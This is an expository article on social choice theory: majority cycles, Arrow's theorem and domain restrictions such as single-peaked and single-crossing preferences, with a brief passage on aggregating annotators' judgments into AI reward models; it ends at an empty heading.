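# Restricting preferences to avoid majority cycles, in social choice and in reward models

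## Majority cycles and the condition of Arrow's theorem that a restriction removes

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision or one ranking. Its best-known difficulty is the majority cycle. When a group compares three or more options two at a time, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even though every voter has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published this observation in 1785. Around 1950, the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow began to study whether cycles can be avoided if voters hold only certain patterns of ranking, and the field has worked on this question ever since. The same question now comes up when developers train AI systems, because they combine many people's conflicting judgments about a model's answers into a single score.

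A committee of three must choose between a low, a middle and a high budget. Voter 1 ranks them low, middle, high; voter 2 ranks them middle, high, low; and voter 3 ranks them high, low, middle. The committee votes on one pair at a time.

| Vote | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low or middle | low | middle | low | low, 2–1 |
| middle or high | middle | middle | high | middle, 2–1 |
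| high or low | low | high | high | high, 2–1 |

So the committee prefers low to middle, middle to high, and high to low. Each member has a best budget, but the committee doesn't, because whichever budget it picks, two of its members would both prefer the same other one.

Committees still reach decisions in such cases, usually by voting in sequence, and the order of the votes determines the winner. If the first vote is low against middle, low wins and then loses to high. If it is middle against high, middle wins and then loses to low. If it is high against low, high wins and then loses to middle. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow eventually defended the demand for a consistent group ranking by arguing that a choice should not depend on the path to it.

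Majority votes can even lead the committee to adopt a budget that all three members consider worse than one they rejected. *Condorcet Domains* (Puppe and Slinko, 2025) gives a case with four options that can be adapted to this committee. Suppose a fourth budget spends as much as the high one but wastes part of the money, and all three voters rank it directly below high. If the committee first votes between high and middle, middle wins. Middle then loses to low, and low loses to the wasteful budget, which the committee adopts. Each vote is two to one.

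### Profiles, domains and the odd number of voters

An alternative is an option to be ranked, such as a budget, a candidate, or a model's answer. A ranking orders the alternatives from best to worst. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings in one decision, so the committee above has a profile of three rankings. A domain is the set of rankings that voters may hold, by rule or by assumption. Three alternatives can be ranked in six ways without ties, and a domain is any selection from those six rankings.

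A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in a pairwise majority vote. The committee has none. A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings from which an odd number of voters can never produce a majority cycle, however many of them hold each ranking. The three rankings in the budget example don't form a Condorcet domain because they can produce a cycle, though they don't always. If more than half of the voters share voter 1's ranking, for example, the majority result is that ranking. Puppe and Slinko point out that a Condorcet winner always exists on a Condorcet domain, and that one still exists after some of the alternatives drop out.

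Here "domain" means a set of rankings. Some authors use it for a set of whole profiles, which allows restrictions on which rankings can occur together. For instance, if two members of a three-person committee always agree, majority rule returns their shared ranking and cannot cycle, whatever that ranking is.

An odd number of voters rules out ties. Without voter 1, the other two voters split on low against middle and on middle against high, but both prefer high to low. Collective indifference on the first two pairs is inconsistent with preferring high to low, even though only one of the three votes produces a majority. Assuming an odd number hides no real cycles, because Puppe and Slinko have a short proof that if an even-numbered group could cycle, an odd-numbered one could too. With an even number of voters, every strict majority has a margin of at least two, so one extra voter with any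 ranking from the domain cannot overturn any of the majorities in a cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's observation concerns one procedure. Arrow, then a graduate student, asked about all procedures at once. He considered any method that takes in everybody's rankings and returns a group ranking, and he wrote down conditions that one might want such a method to meet. In their modern form there are five:

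- Universal domain: the method must handle every combination of rankings that voters could conceivably hold.
- Ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two.
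- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everybody else thinks.

Arrow's theorem is that with at least three alternatives and at least two voters, no method meets all five.

Majority rule meets four of Arrow's five conditions. It gives an answer for every profile, respects unanimity, compares two alternatives using only the voters' rankings of those two, and has no dictator. It fails the ordering condition because its answer can be a cycle, though this is rare with three voters. Three voters can combine the six strict rankings in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. In six of the 12, each voter has a different one of the three budget rankings, and in the other six, each has a different one of those rankings reversed. (If voters may also declare ties, there are 13 rankings and 2,197 profiles.) Universal domain requires the rule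 to work for every profile, so those 12 are enough to disqualify majority rule.

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) recount in *Arrow on domain conditions* that Arrow originally required only one "free triple", a set of three alternatives that voters may rank in every possible way. Julian Blau found in 1957 that one free triple is not enough when there are more than three alternatives, and he repaired the theorem by requiring every triple to be free. Arrow switched to universal domain, which allows every ranking of the full list, in his 1963 edition. It has been the standard condition since, although it is stronger than the theorem needs. The theorem still applies when many rankings of the full list are ruled out, as long as voters can rank every three alternatives in any way.

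### Where the proof uses a cycle

In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) describes Arrow's own proof strategy as progressively shrinking a decisive group of voters. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members agree on how to rank a pair of options, the collective ranking follows them. Weak Pareto makes the whole electorate decisive. Any decisive group with at least two members can be split in two. Suppose the first part ranks the budgets low, middle, high, the second part ranks them middle, high, low, and everyone outside the group ranks them high, low, middle.

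Both parts prefer middle to high, so the collective ranking puts middle above high. If it also puts low above high, the first part has prevailed alone, because everybody else prefers high to low. If it does not, consistency requires it to put middle above low, which only the second part prefers. Either way, a smaller group has won a pair against the opposition of all other voters. By independence, it wins that pair in every profile where voters divide the same way on it. A further step, which uses more freely chosen profiles, extends the win to all pairs, so the smaller group is decisive as well. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

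The three blocs in this argument rank the budgets the same way the three committee members did. To give a consistent answer for this cyclic profile, a method has to let one bloc overrule the other two, and universal domain requires the method to handle the profile.

Proofs of Arrow's theorem differ in how openly they display the cycle. In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) builds one proof on profiles in which voters' rankings differ only by moving top alternatives to the bottom, which is the budget pattern for any number of alternatives. His first proof instead moves a single alternative from the bottom to the top of one voter's ranking after another, and the full cycle never appears. Even so, voters in that proof must be able to rearrange the remaining alternatives in any order. A typical proof requires that voters be free to rank some three alternatives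 in any order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the theorem explains. Wherever voters have that freedom, a cyclic profile is possible.

D'Antoni makes the link to Condorcet explicit by proving that every non-dictatorial method satisfying the Pareto and independence conditions yields a cycle at some profile. With three voters and no ties, one can check this by hand because only eight candidate methods remain. Three are dictatorships. One is majority rule, and another is its opposite, which sides with the minority unless the vote is unanimous; both produce a cycle at the budget profile. The other three each have an "inverse dictator", a voter whose preferences the group reverses unless everyone agrees.

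Inverse dictatorships fail at different profiles. Suppose the inverse dictator ranks the budgets high, middle, low, while the other two voters rank them middle, high, low and high, low, middle. The group takes low over middle and middle over high, to spite the inverse dictator, and high over low because all three voters want that. Majority rule has no trouble with the same profile and returns high, middle, low. So forbidding the profiles on which majorities cycle rescues majority rule in particular, and it need not rescue anything else. (The check by hand does not scale, incidentally: there are 128 candidate methods with four voters and more than two billion with six, so D'Antoni's general proof identifies the offending profile directly.)

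*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends this result to voters who may be indifferent between alternatives. It also strengthens the result by showing that some profile yields a cycle through every alternative. A cycle among three alternatives can still leave the group with a winner if a fourth beats them all, but a cycle through every alternative leaves no winner.

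Majority rule satisfies the Pareto and independence conditions on any domain, and on a Condorcet domain with an odd number of voters it also satisfies ordering. Non-dictatorship needs a separate check, because a restriction can create a "dictator" by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Zelig, a committee member who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three he is always in the majority, so he is a dictator by Arrow's definition even though he only follows others. This cannot happen if there are at least three voters, the domain contains at least two different rankings, and each voter may hold any of them independently of the others. The other voters can then all oppose any one voter on some pair of alternatives.

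### Other ways out

Restricting the domain gives up the first of Arrow's conditions and keeps the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also covers the other main approaches. A group can give up independence and use more than pairwise information, as the Borda count does by awarding points for each alternative's position in a ranking. It can accept a collective ranking that is incomplete or not fully transitive, although Allan Gibbard proved that relaxing transitivity just for ties leaves only oligarchies, in which a fixed set of voters decides jointly and each member has a veto. Or it can compare strengths of preference between people, as utilitarians do when they add up welfare. Arrow considered such comparisons meaningless, but the economist Amartya Sen defended their use in judgments of social welfare.

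### A rule about ballots or an assumption about voters

A restriction can be a rule about which rankings voters may submit or an assumption about which rankings will occur. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the two can go wrong in quite different ways.

Suppose the committee adopts a rule that no ballot may rank the middle budget last, which for three alternatives amounts to single-peakedness. The ballots then cannot produce a majority cycle, whatever the members think. But voter 3 thinks the middle budget is worst, and so has to submit a different ranking. The obvious substitute is high, middle, low, which keeps voter 3's favourite on top. With that ballot the middle budget beats both others, which is voter 3's worst outcome. If voter 3 submitted low, middle, high instead, the low budget would win, which is voter 3's second choice. The rule therefore removes the cycle from the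 ballots but not from the members' actual preferences, and it gives one member a reason to misreport.

A restriction that is only an assumption about people's preferences still lets everyone submit a sincere ranking. Arrow defended universal domain on the grounds that someone who designs a method without prior knowledge of people's tastes must prepare for every combination of them. By the same reasoning, a designer who does know something about those tastes can prepare for fewer combinations. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of his or her own slice, the method doesn't need to provide for a voter who would rather have less. (This assumption doesn't prevent cycles, but it illustrates a domain restriction.) When an assumption does rule out cycles, the guarantee is only as good as the designer's knowledge, and a cycle can come back if someone submits a ranking that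 the designer assumed nobody would have.

### Annotators and reward models

An annotator is a person who judges which of two answers from an AI model is better. Developers use many such judgments to train a reward model, a function that gives each answer a single score that should reflect human preference, and then train the AI model to give answers with high scores. Combining the judgments raises the same problem the committee faced, with annotators as the voters and answers as the alternatives. If one answer scores above a second and the second above a third, the first must score above the third. So if three annotators disagree about three answers in the way the committee disagreed about budgets, no set of scores can agree with the majority on every pair. Arrow's theorem also applies to orderings other than voters' preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social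 choice notes, but how much it matters in each new setting depends on whether its five conditions are reasonable there.

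## Single-peaked preferences: ordering the alternatives on a line

Budgets have a natural order, from low to high. Voter 3 in the three-member committee ranked them high, low, middle, although one would expect a member whose favourite is the high budget to prefer the middle one to the low one. In 1948 Duncan Black proposed a condition that excludes such rankings, and Arrow arrived at it independently soon afterwards. Economists call preferences that meet this condition single-peaked, and it is still the most famous restriction in social choice.

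### Black's condition

Preferences are single-peaked when all the alternatives lie on one line, in the same order for every voter, and each voter has a favourite, called the peak, and, on either side, likes alternatives less the further they are from the peak. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, define this precisely by requiring that whenever one alternative lies between a voter's peak and another alternative, the voter prefers the one in between. Their example of a violation is a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% and who ranks 70% second and 40% third.

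Suppose a committee can choose a budget of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 million. A member with single-peaked preferences and a peak at 30 must prefer 20 to 10, and 40 to 50. The condition doesn't determine how the member ranks budgets on opposite sides of the peak, so 10 may come above or below 40. Distance from the peak doesn't determine this either, so the member may prefer 50 to 20, although 50 is further from 30.

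Elkind and colleagues prove that two other descriptions are equivalent to this one. The first is that a voter has no "valley", meaning that among any three alternatives, the one between the other two on the line is never the voter's least favourite. The second is that a voter's top two alternatives, top three, and so on always form an unbroken stretch of the line. Therefore, only an alternative at one end of the line can come last in a voter's ranking.

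### Why the three-voter cycle fits no line

Rearranging the line doesn't help in the original committee, because any order puts one of the three budgets between the other two, and some voter ranks that budget last. Voter 1 ranks the high budget last, voter 2 the low one, and voter 3 the middle one. The order low, high, middle fails because of voter 1, and the order middle, low, high fails because of voter 2.

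The same reasoning excludes every majority cycle. Suppose that all voters have single-peaked preferences on one line and that majorities cycle among three alternatives. Call the alternative that lies between the other two M. In the cycle, some alternative X beats M, and the remaining one, Y, beats X. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, so some voter prefers Y to X and X to M. That voter ranks M last of the three, but a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle alternative last. Longer cycles cannot occur either, because with an odd number of voters any majority cycle contains a cycle of three.

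### The median voter theorem

This argument shows that a majority ranking exists, but not which alternative is at the top. Black identified the top alternative as the median peak. Suppose five members have peaks at 10, 10, 30, 50 and 50. The median is 30, and it beats each of the other four alternatives in a majority vote.

| Vote | Peaks of the members who choose 30 | Peaks of the members who oppose it | Result |
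|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 10 | 30, 50, 50 | 10, 10 | 30 wins, 3–2 |
| 30 or 20 | 30, 50, 50 | 10, 10 | 30 wins, 3–2 |
| 30 or 40 | 10, 10, 30 | 50, 50 | 30 wins, 3–2 |
| 30 or 50 | 10, 10, 30 | 50, 50 | 30 wins, 3–2 |

A budget of 30 beats any lower budget because the median member and everyone with a higher peak vote for it. For each of them, 30 is either their peak or lies between their peak and the lower budget. It beats any higher budget because the median member and everyone with a lower peak vote for it. Each group is a majority by the definition of a median. The same reasoning works for any odd number of single-peaked voters, so the median peak is always the Condorcet winner, a result known as the median voter theorem. The winner need not be a popular first choice, since only one member here likes 30 best, while 10 and 50 have two supporters each.

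To get the rest of the majority ranking, we remove the winner and repeat. Removing an alternative cannot create a valley, so everybody is still single-peaked on what remains. Suppose the member in the middle ranks the budgets 30, 20, 40, 10, 50. Without 30, this member's favourite is 20, the peaks are 10, 10, 20, 50 and 50, and 20 wins. Without 30 and 20, the peaks are 10, 10, 40, 50 and 50, and 40 wins. In the last vote, 10 beats 50. The majority ranking is 30, 20, 40, 10, 50, and each budget beats all those below it.

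That happens to be the middle member's own ranking, but the majority doesn't always agree with the median voter on every pair. An example adapted from Elkind and colleagues has three members and four budgets. The first member ranks the budgets 10, 20, 30, 40; the second, 20, 30, 40, 10; and the third, 30, 20, 10, 40. The majority ranking is 20, 30, 10, 40, which nobody submitted, because different members are the median at different stages of the removal. The majority ranking is still always single-peaked on the same line as the voters' rankings.

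With an even number of voters, several alternatives can be unbeaten, though strict majorities still cannot cycle. If six members have peaks at 10, 10, 20, 40, 40 and 50, then 20, 30 and 40 all tie with one another, and none of them loses to 10 or 50.

### Why it is safe to report one's true peak

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better outcome by misreporting his or her preferences. This is hard to achieve in general. As Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, recall, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when voters may hold any preferences, only dictatorships are strategy-proof among the rules that can elect every alternative. (The theorem assumes at least three alternatives.)

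When preferences are single-peaked, the committee can get around the theorem by asking each member for a peak and adopting the median. In the example, a member with a peak at 10 would like something lower than 30, but any report up to 30 leaves the median where it is. A report of 40 would raise the outcome to 40, which this member likes even less. Similarly, the members at 50 want a higher outcome but could only lower it by misreporting, and the member at 30 already has the best outcome. Groups of voters cannot gain by coordinating their reports either.

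The average doesn't have this property. Suppose the committee may adopt any amount and the peaks are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 50, which average 32. The member with a peak at 30 can report 20 instead, and the average falls to 30. The member with a peak at 20 also has a reason to report 10. Under the median, the outcome would be 30, and neither member could gain from a false report.

The median is strategy-proof for a more general reason, which doesn't depend on ordering the alternatives on a line. Elkind and colleagues show that choosing the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof on any set of profiles that all have one. Suppose A wins, but some voter prefers B. The majority that prefers A to B doesn't include this voter, so it remains whatever ranking this voter submits. B therefore still loses to A and cannot become the Condorcet winner.

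The guarantee covers only voters whose real preferences are single-peaked. Voter 3 in the three-member committee, who likes the middle budget least, would still gain by naming the low budget instead of the high one.

### Moulin's generalised medians

The median isn't the only strategy-proof rule for single-peaked voters. Choosing the lowest reported peak is also strategy-proof, for much the same reason. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described a family of such rules, which add fixed ballots to the voters' own and take the median of them all. Later authors call the fixed ballots phantom voters, and the rule's designer places them in advance. With *n* voters there are *n* − 1 phantoms, so the rule takes the median of 2*n* − 1 positions, which is always an odd number.

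For five voters there are four phantoms. The table shows some choices when the voters' peaks are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 50.

| Fixed ballots | Outcome | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 50, 50 | 30 | the ordinary median |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | the lowest peak |
| 10, 10, 10, 50 | 20 | the second-lowest peak |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 40, unless all peaks lie on the same side of it |

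By Moulin's theorem, these generalised medians are exactly the rules that are anonymous (it doesn't matter who submits which ballot), efficient (they never choose an alternative if there is another that everybody prefers) and strategy-proof.

The main step of the argument is that, under a strategy-proof rule, if a voter's peak is below the outcome, moving that ballot further down cannot change the outcome. Otherwise, some single-peaked voter would gain by misreporting. The same holds for moving ballots above the outcome further up. One can therefore move all the ballots below the outcome to the bottom of the line, and all those above it to the top, without changing the outcome. The rule's outcomes when every ballot is at one of the two extremes thus determine its outcomes everywhere else. By anonymity, only the number of voters at each extreme matters. Efficiency fixes the outcome when all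 voters are at the same extreme. With five voters, that leaves the cases with one, two, three or four voters at the top, and the outcomes in those cases are the four phantoms.

According to *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark 2011), dropping efficiency raises the number of phantoms to *n* + 1. For five voters, six phantoms at 30 would make the outcome 30 whatever anyone reported. Dropping anonymity as well requires a separate number for every subset of the voters, or 32 numbers for five voters, and allows dictatorships. Moulin considered only rules that ask for peaks and ignore the rest of each ranking. Weymark shows that this restriction excludes no efficient, strategy-proof rules, because all such rules depend only on the peaks.

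The ordinary median can ignore a large minority, so a designer might prefer another generalised median. If three members want 10 and two want 50, the ordinary median is 10. With phantoms evenly spaced at 18, 26, 34 and 42, the outcome is 26, which is two fifths of the way from 10 to 50. Jennings and colleagues prove that evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional in this way. But three of the five members prefer 10 to 26, so a proportional rule has to overrule majorities.

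This freedom comes from the shared line. Elkind and colleagues report a theorem by Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly about the much larger set of all profiles that have a Condorcet winner. For an odd number of voters, the only strategy-proof rule on that set is the one that chooses the Condorcet winner, apart from dictatorships and rules that can never elect some of the alternatives. The designer has more strategy-proof rules to choose from when more is assumed about the voters' preferences.

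In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) single out the ordinary median without assuming strategy-proofness. They consider a designer who sees the peaks but not the full rankings. If the peaks are 10, 10, 30, 50 and 50, the designer can't tell whether a majority prefers 20 to 40, because that depends on the member whose peak is 30. Their first requirement, peak-robustness, is that no rejected alternative beats a chosen one by majority under any full rankings consistent with the peaks. Their second is that changes in the most extreme peaks don't affect the outcome, just as a good statistical estimate doesn't depend on outliers. The median is the only efficient rule that meets both requirements.

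### Arrow's version: a separate line for each three alternatives

The proof that cycles cannot occur used a line for three alternatives at a time. Arrow's weaker condition requires only that, for every three alternatives, all voters be single-peaked on some line. These lines need not combine into a single line for all the alternatives. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) states Arrow's condition equivalently as a never condition: of any three alternatives, there is one that no voter ranks last among them.

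Adding a fourth option, postponing the decision, to the low, middle and high budgets shows the difference. One faction ranks the options low, postpone, middle, high, and the other ranks them high, postpone, middle, low. Neither faction puts the middle budget last among the three budgets, and neither puts postponement last in any group of three, so Arrow's condition holds, but Black's does not. The low and high budgets must be the two ends of the line because each is one faction's last choice. The first faction prefers postponement to the middle budget, so postponement must be nearer the low end than the middle budget is. By the same argument, the second faction's ranking requires postponement to be nearer the high end.

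In *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024), Markström, Riis and Zhou used a computer to count the largest possible domains of this kind, treating two as the same if they differ only in the names of the alternatives. They found two for four alternatives, six for five, and 1,066,496 for nine, and in each case only one is Black's. For a given number of alternatives, all of these domains contain the same number of rankings, so Arrow's version allows more kinds of domain than Black's, but no larger ones.

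The domains differ in how freely alternatives can move among the top places. With five budgets, Black's condition lets every budget come first, second or third in somebody's ranking, and Markström and colleagues prove that no domain of Arrow's type allows more freedom. In the most restrictive domains, such as the one with postponement, one alternative is always first or second. Under Arrow's version, a committee can't find the winner just by asking for peaks. Without a common line there is no median peak, so the committee has to compare alternatives in pairs.

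### Trees: a winner without a full ranking

In 1982 the economist Gabrielle Demange replaced the line with a tree, a network with exactly one route between any two points. A voter's preferences are single-peaked on a tree if alternatives get worse with each step along every route away from the voter's peak. Elkind and colleagues suggest that this suits political parties that line up from left to right except at the extremes. It may be hard to say whether an environmental party is further left than a women's rights party, and a tree can put them on separate branches.

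Suppose three villages, A, B and C, are each connected by road to a junction, and a council must build a clinic at one of these four places. Each village has one councillor, who ranks that village first and the junction second. The councillor from A ranks B third and C last, the one from B ranks C third and A last, and the one from C ranks A third and B last. The junction beats each village by two votes to one. Among the villages, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

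Demange proved that with an odd number of voters there is always a Condorcet winner, as there is here. One can find it by starting anywhere on the tree and moving to a neighbouring alternative whenever a majority prefers it. The walk never turns back, because a majority prefers each new alternative to the one before, and it cannot loop, because a tree has no loops. So it ends at an alternative that beats all its neighbours. It also beats every alternative further away. If D is a more distant alternative and N is the first stop on the way to it, a majority prefers the end point to N. Each voter in that majority must also prefer N to D, since otherwise N would be worse than both the end point and D despite lying between them, which single-peaked preferences rule out. The same majority therefore prefers the end point to D.

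The theorem protects the winner only. If the junction turns out to be unsuitable for building, the council has to choose among three villages in a cycle. The same can happen on any tree with a point where three or more branches meet, and Demange showed that a full majority ranking is guaranteed only if the tree is a line. A tree is enough for a group that needs one decision from a fixed list, but a group that needs a ranking, or a reserve choice, needs a line. (Joining the ends of a line to make a circle destroys both guarantees.)

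### Where the assumption fails

Any single ranking is single-peaked on some line, since one can lay the alternatives out in the order of that ranking. Voter 3's ranking, for example, fits the line high, low, middle. The restriction is that voters must agree about which alternatives lie between which others, though they can disagree completely about which is best. If some voters order candidates by economic policy and others by religion, each group may be single-peaked on its own line while the electorate as a whole is not.

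Even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, the median ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose three members want a budget of 10 but would accept 50 almost as happily, while a budget of 10 would force the other two to close their departments. The median is still 10. The median is safe from exaggeration because it ignores how far the other ballots lie from it, so it would be hard to account for strength of feeling without losing strategy-proofness. Evenly spaced phantoms give the two members some influence, but that influence depends on their number rather than on how strongly they feel.

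Demange proved that the guarantee fails if any other ranking is added to the full set of rankings that are single-peaked on a given line or tree, because some profile then has no Condorcet winner. A voter who prefers both ends to the middle has such a ranking, and in a committee of three, one such voter can cause a cycle. In a larger group, a single exception rarely does. Suppose 100 members of a committee of 101 have single-peaked preferences on the line low, middle, high, and the last member ranks the budgets high, low, middle. A cycle occurs only if exactly 50 of the 100 rank them low, middle, high and the other 50 all put low last, with at least one of those 50 preferring middle to high.

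However, voters who dislike the middle option can change the result without causing a cycle. In late 2018, shortly before the British parliament was due to vote on Theresa May's agreement for leaving the European Union, the pollster YouGov asked 20,910 people to rank three options: her deal, leaving with no deal, and remaining. The deal was the compromise, so the natural line is Remain, Deal, No Deal. Excluding people who didn't know, YouGov's model put first choices at 46% for Remain and 27% for each of the others. If everyone's preferences had been single-peaked on that line, everyone whose first choice was Remain or No Deal would have ranked the deal second, and the deal would have beaten each of the other options head to head.

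| Contest | If all voters were single-peaked | YouGov's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 73–27 | 65–35 |
| Deal or Remain | 54–46 | 50–50 |

The differences imply that about 8% of voters ranked Remain first and the deal last, and that another 4% ranked No Deal first and the deal last. No cycle resulted, because Remain also beat No Deal, by 52% to 48%. But these voters turned what would have been a clear win for the deal, the median option, into a near tie, with Remain ahead by a fraction of a percentage point.

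Such preferences also occur outside Brexit. Patrick Egan's *Do something politics and double peaked policy preferences* (2014) used specially designed national surveys to study Americans' views on problems that current policy seemed to handle badly. Many respondents simply wanted the government to act, and preferred both a liberal and a conservative policy to the moderate status quo. This pattern was less common on issues where people disagreed about the goal itself, and became more common when outside events made the public more worried about a problem. The assumption of a single peak is therefore least reliable on issues where people most want change.

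## Single-crossing preferences: ordering the voters on a line

Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be placed on a line so that, for every pair of alternatives, all the voters who prefer the first are on one side of all those who prefer the second. The preference between any two alternatives therefore switches at most once along the line. Unlike Black's condition, which puts the alternatives on a line, single-crossing doesn't require the alternatives to have any order.

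Suppose a committee of five must choose an income tax rate of 20%, 40% or 60%, and the government will divide the revenue equally among all residents. We order the members by how much they can earn in a year.

| Voter | Annual pay | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 17,000 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 19,000 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
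| 5 | 40,000 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Each pair of rates switches once, though not all at the same point.

| Pair | Prefer the higher rate | Prefer the lower rate | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 40% | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20%, 4–1 |
| 20% or 60% | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 60%, 3–2 |
| 40% or 60% | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 60%, 4–1 |

The three members of the original budget committee cannot line up like this. In a line of three, the voter in the middle has to agree with the outer two whenever they agree with each other. Voter 1 can't stand in the middle because voters 2 and 3 both prefer high to low and voter 1 doesn't. Voter 2 can't because voters 1 and 3 both prefer low to middle and voter 2 doesn't, and voter 3 can't because voters 1 and 2 both prefer middle to high and voter 3 doesn't.

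### The middle voter's ranking is the majority ranking

In the tax committee, the majority ranking is 60%, 20%, 40%, which is also voter 3's ranking. The majority ranking matches the middle voter's in any single-crossing profile with an odd number of voters. For each pair of alternatives, the voters who prefer the winner form an unbroken stretch from one end of the line. That stretch contains more than half of the voters, so it includes the middle voter. The majority therefore agrees with the middle voter on every pair, and since that voter's preferences contain no cycle, the majority's don't either.

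With an even number of voters, two are in the middle. One alternative beats another only if both middle voters prefer it, and the two alternatives tie if the middle voters disagree.

In *Representative Voter Theorems*, Rothstein (1991) defines a representative voter as someone whose preferences match the majority's on every pair of alternatives, and points out that the median voter is not one in general. Under single-peakedness, removing the winner can make a different voter the median, whereas under single-crossing the order of voters, and therefore the median voter, stays the same whichever alternatives are left. If the tax committee learned that a rate of 60% was illegal, it could adopt voter 3's second choice.

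The committee can also find its winner by asking members only for their favourites and taking the median, and nobody gains by misreporting. However, it has fewer other strategy-proof rules to choose from than a single-peaked committee does. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, considers domains to which no ranking can be added without violating single-crossing, such as the four different rankings in the table. On these domains, the anonymous, strategy-proof rules that always choose a unanimous favourite are Moulin's generalised medians, but with fixed ballots only on alternatives that some ranking in the domain puts first.

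The tax committee shows why. No ranking in the table puts 40% first, but suppose the designer places all four fixed ballots there. Suppose also that four members favour 60% and the fifth ranks the rates 20%, 60%, 40%. If everyone votes honestly, the median of the nine ballots is 40%, the fifth member's last choice. By claiming to favour 60%, the fifth member can raise the median to 60%, their second choice.

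### Voting on an income tax

*Recognizing and Eliciting Weakly Single Crossing Profiles on Trees* (Dey, 2018) credits the single-crossing domain to James Mirrlees, whose 1971 theory of income taxation describes people with the same tastes but different earning power. In the following years, Thomas Romer and Kevin Roberts studied majority voting in such a population. *Politics and Income Taxes* (Berliant and Boyer, 2022) explains that Romer and Roberts assumed a single tax rate on all earnings and an equal payment to everyone, and let people choose how much to work. Preferences over tax rates then need not be single-peaked, but they are single-crossing.

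A simplified version of this model produces the five rankings above. Suppose a rate of 20% funds a payment of 4,000 to each resident, 40% funds 7,000 and 60% funds 9,500. The payments rise more slowly than the rates because some people stop working. Suppose also that everybody regards the effort of a year's work as a cost of 10,000.

Voter 4, who can earn 20,000, keeps 16,000 at the lowest rate. Subtracting the effort and adding the payment leaves 10,000. The same calculation for the middle rate gives 9,000. At the highest rate, working would leave voter 4 only 8,000 of earnings, which isn't worth the effort, so this voter stops working and lives on the 9,500 payment. The middle rate is voter 4's last choice because it takes a large share of earnings without providing a payment large enough to replace them.

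The preferences are still single-crossing because a higher rate raises everyone's payment by the same amount, while the loss of after-tax earnings, minus any effort saved by not working, is at least as large for people who can earn more. If one voter prefers the higher rate, so does everyone with lower pay. With these numbers, voters prefer 40% to 20% only if their annual pay is below 16,250, 60% to 20% only if it is below 19,375, and 60% to 40% only if it is below about 20,800.

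Economists find single-crossing natural here because it follows from the Spence–Mirrlees condition, which they often assume. In this setting, the Spence–Mirrlees condition means that people with more earning power need a larger payment to accept a slightly higher tax rate. Saporiti notes that, under mild technical assumptions, the two conditions are equivalent. Roberts had his own version of single-crossing, called hierarchical adherence, and other authors proposed more. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that these versions either imply a general single-crossing condition or are equivalent to it.

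The same reasoning applies wherever one characteristic determines how people weigh a benefit against a drawback. Saporiti gives the example of an army that would rather concede a large territory than run a high risk of war. A weaker army, which expects less from fighting, should then prefer the large concession too.

The tax result depends on which tax schedules voters can choose from. Most real income taxes have several brackets, and Berliant and Boyer explain that one should not expect a Condorcet winner when voters can choose any schedule of rates. Gans and Smart could extend the result to schedules with several rates only by limiting which schedules may compete.

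### Neither condition implies the other

The tax committee's preferences are single-crossing but not single-peaked on any line. If they were single-peaked, every voter's last choice would be at one of the line's two ends, so at most two alternatives could be ranked last. But three are, since voter 1 ranks 20% last, voters 2 to 4 rank 40% last, and voter 5 ranks 60% last.

The earlier example of three members with single-peaked preferences over budgets of 10, 20, 30 and 40 shows that single-peaked preferences need not be single-crossing. A single-crossing profile of three voters always has a representative voter, who holds the majority ranking, but none of these members held it. Such an example needs at least four alternatives. With only low, middle and high, the four single-peaked rankings can be ordered low–middle–high, middle–low–high, middle–high–low, high–middle–low, so that each pair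 of alternatives switches once.

Elkind and colleagues show that a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked if every alternative is some voter's favourite. The tax committee does not meet this condition, because 40% is nobody's favourite. A new member who liked 40% best would have to stand to the left of voter 2, because among the current members only voter 1 prefers 40% to 20%, and to the right of voter 4, because only voter 5 prefers 40% to 60%. No place on the line meets both requirements.

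### Voters and alternatives as points on one line

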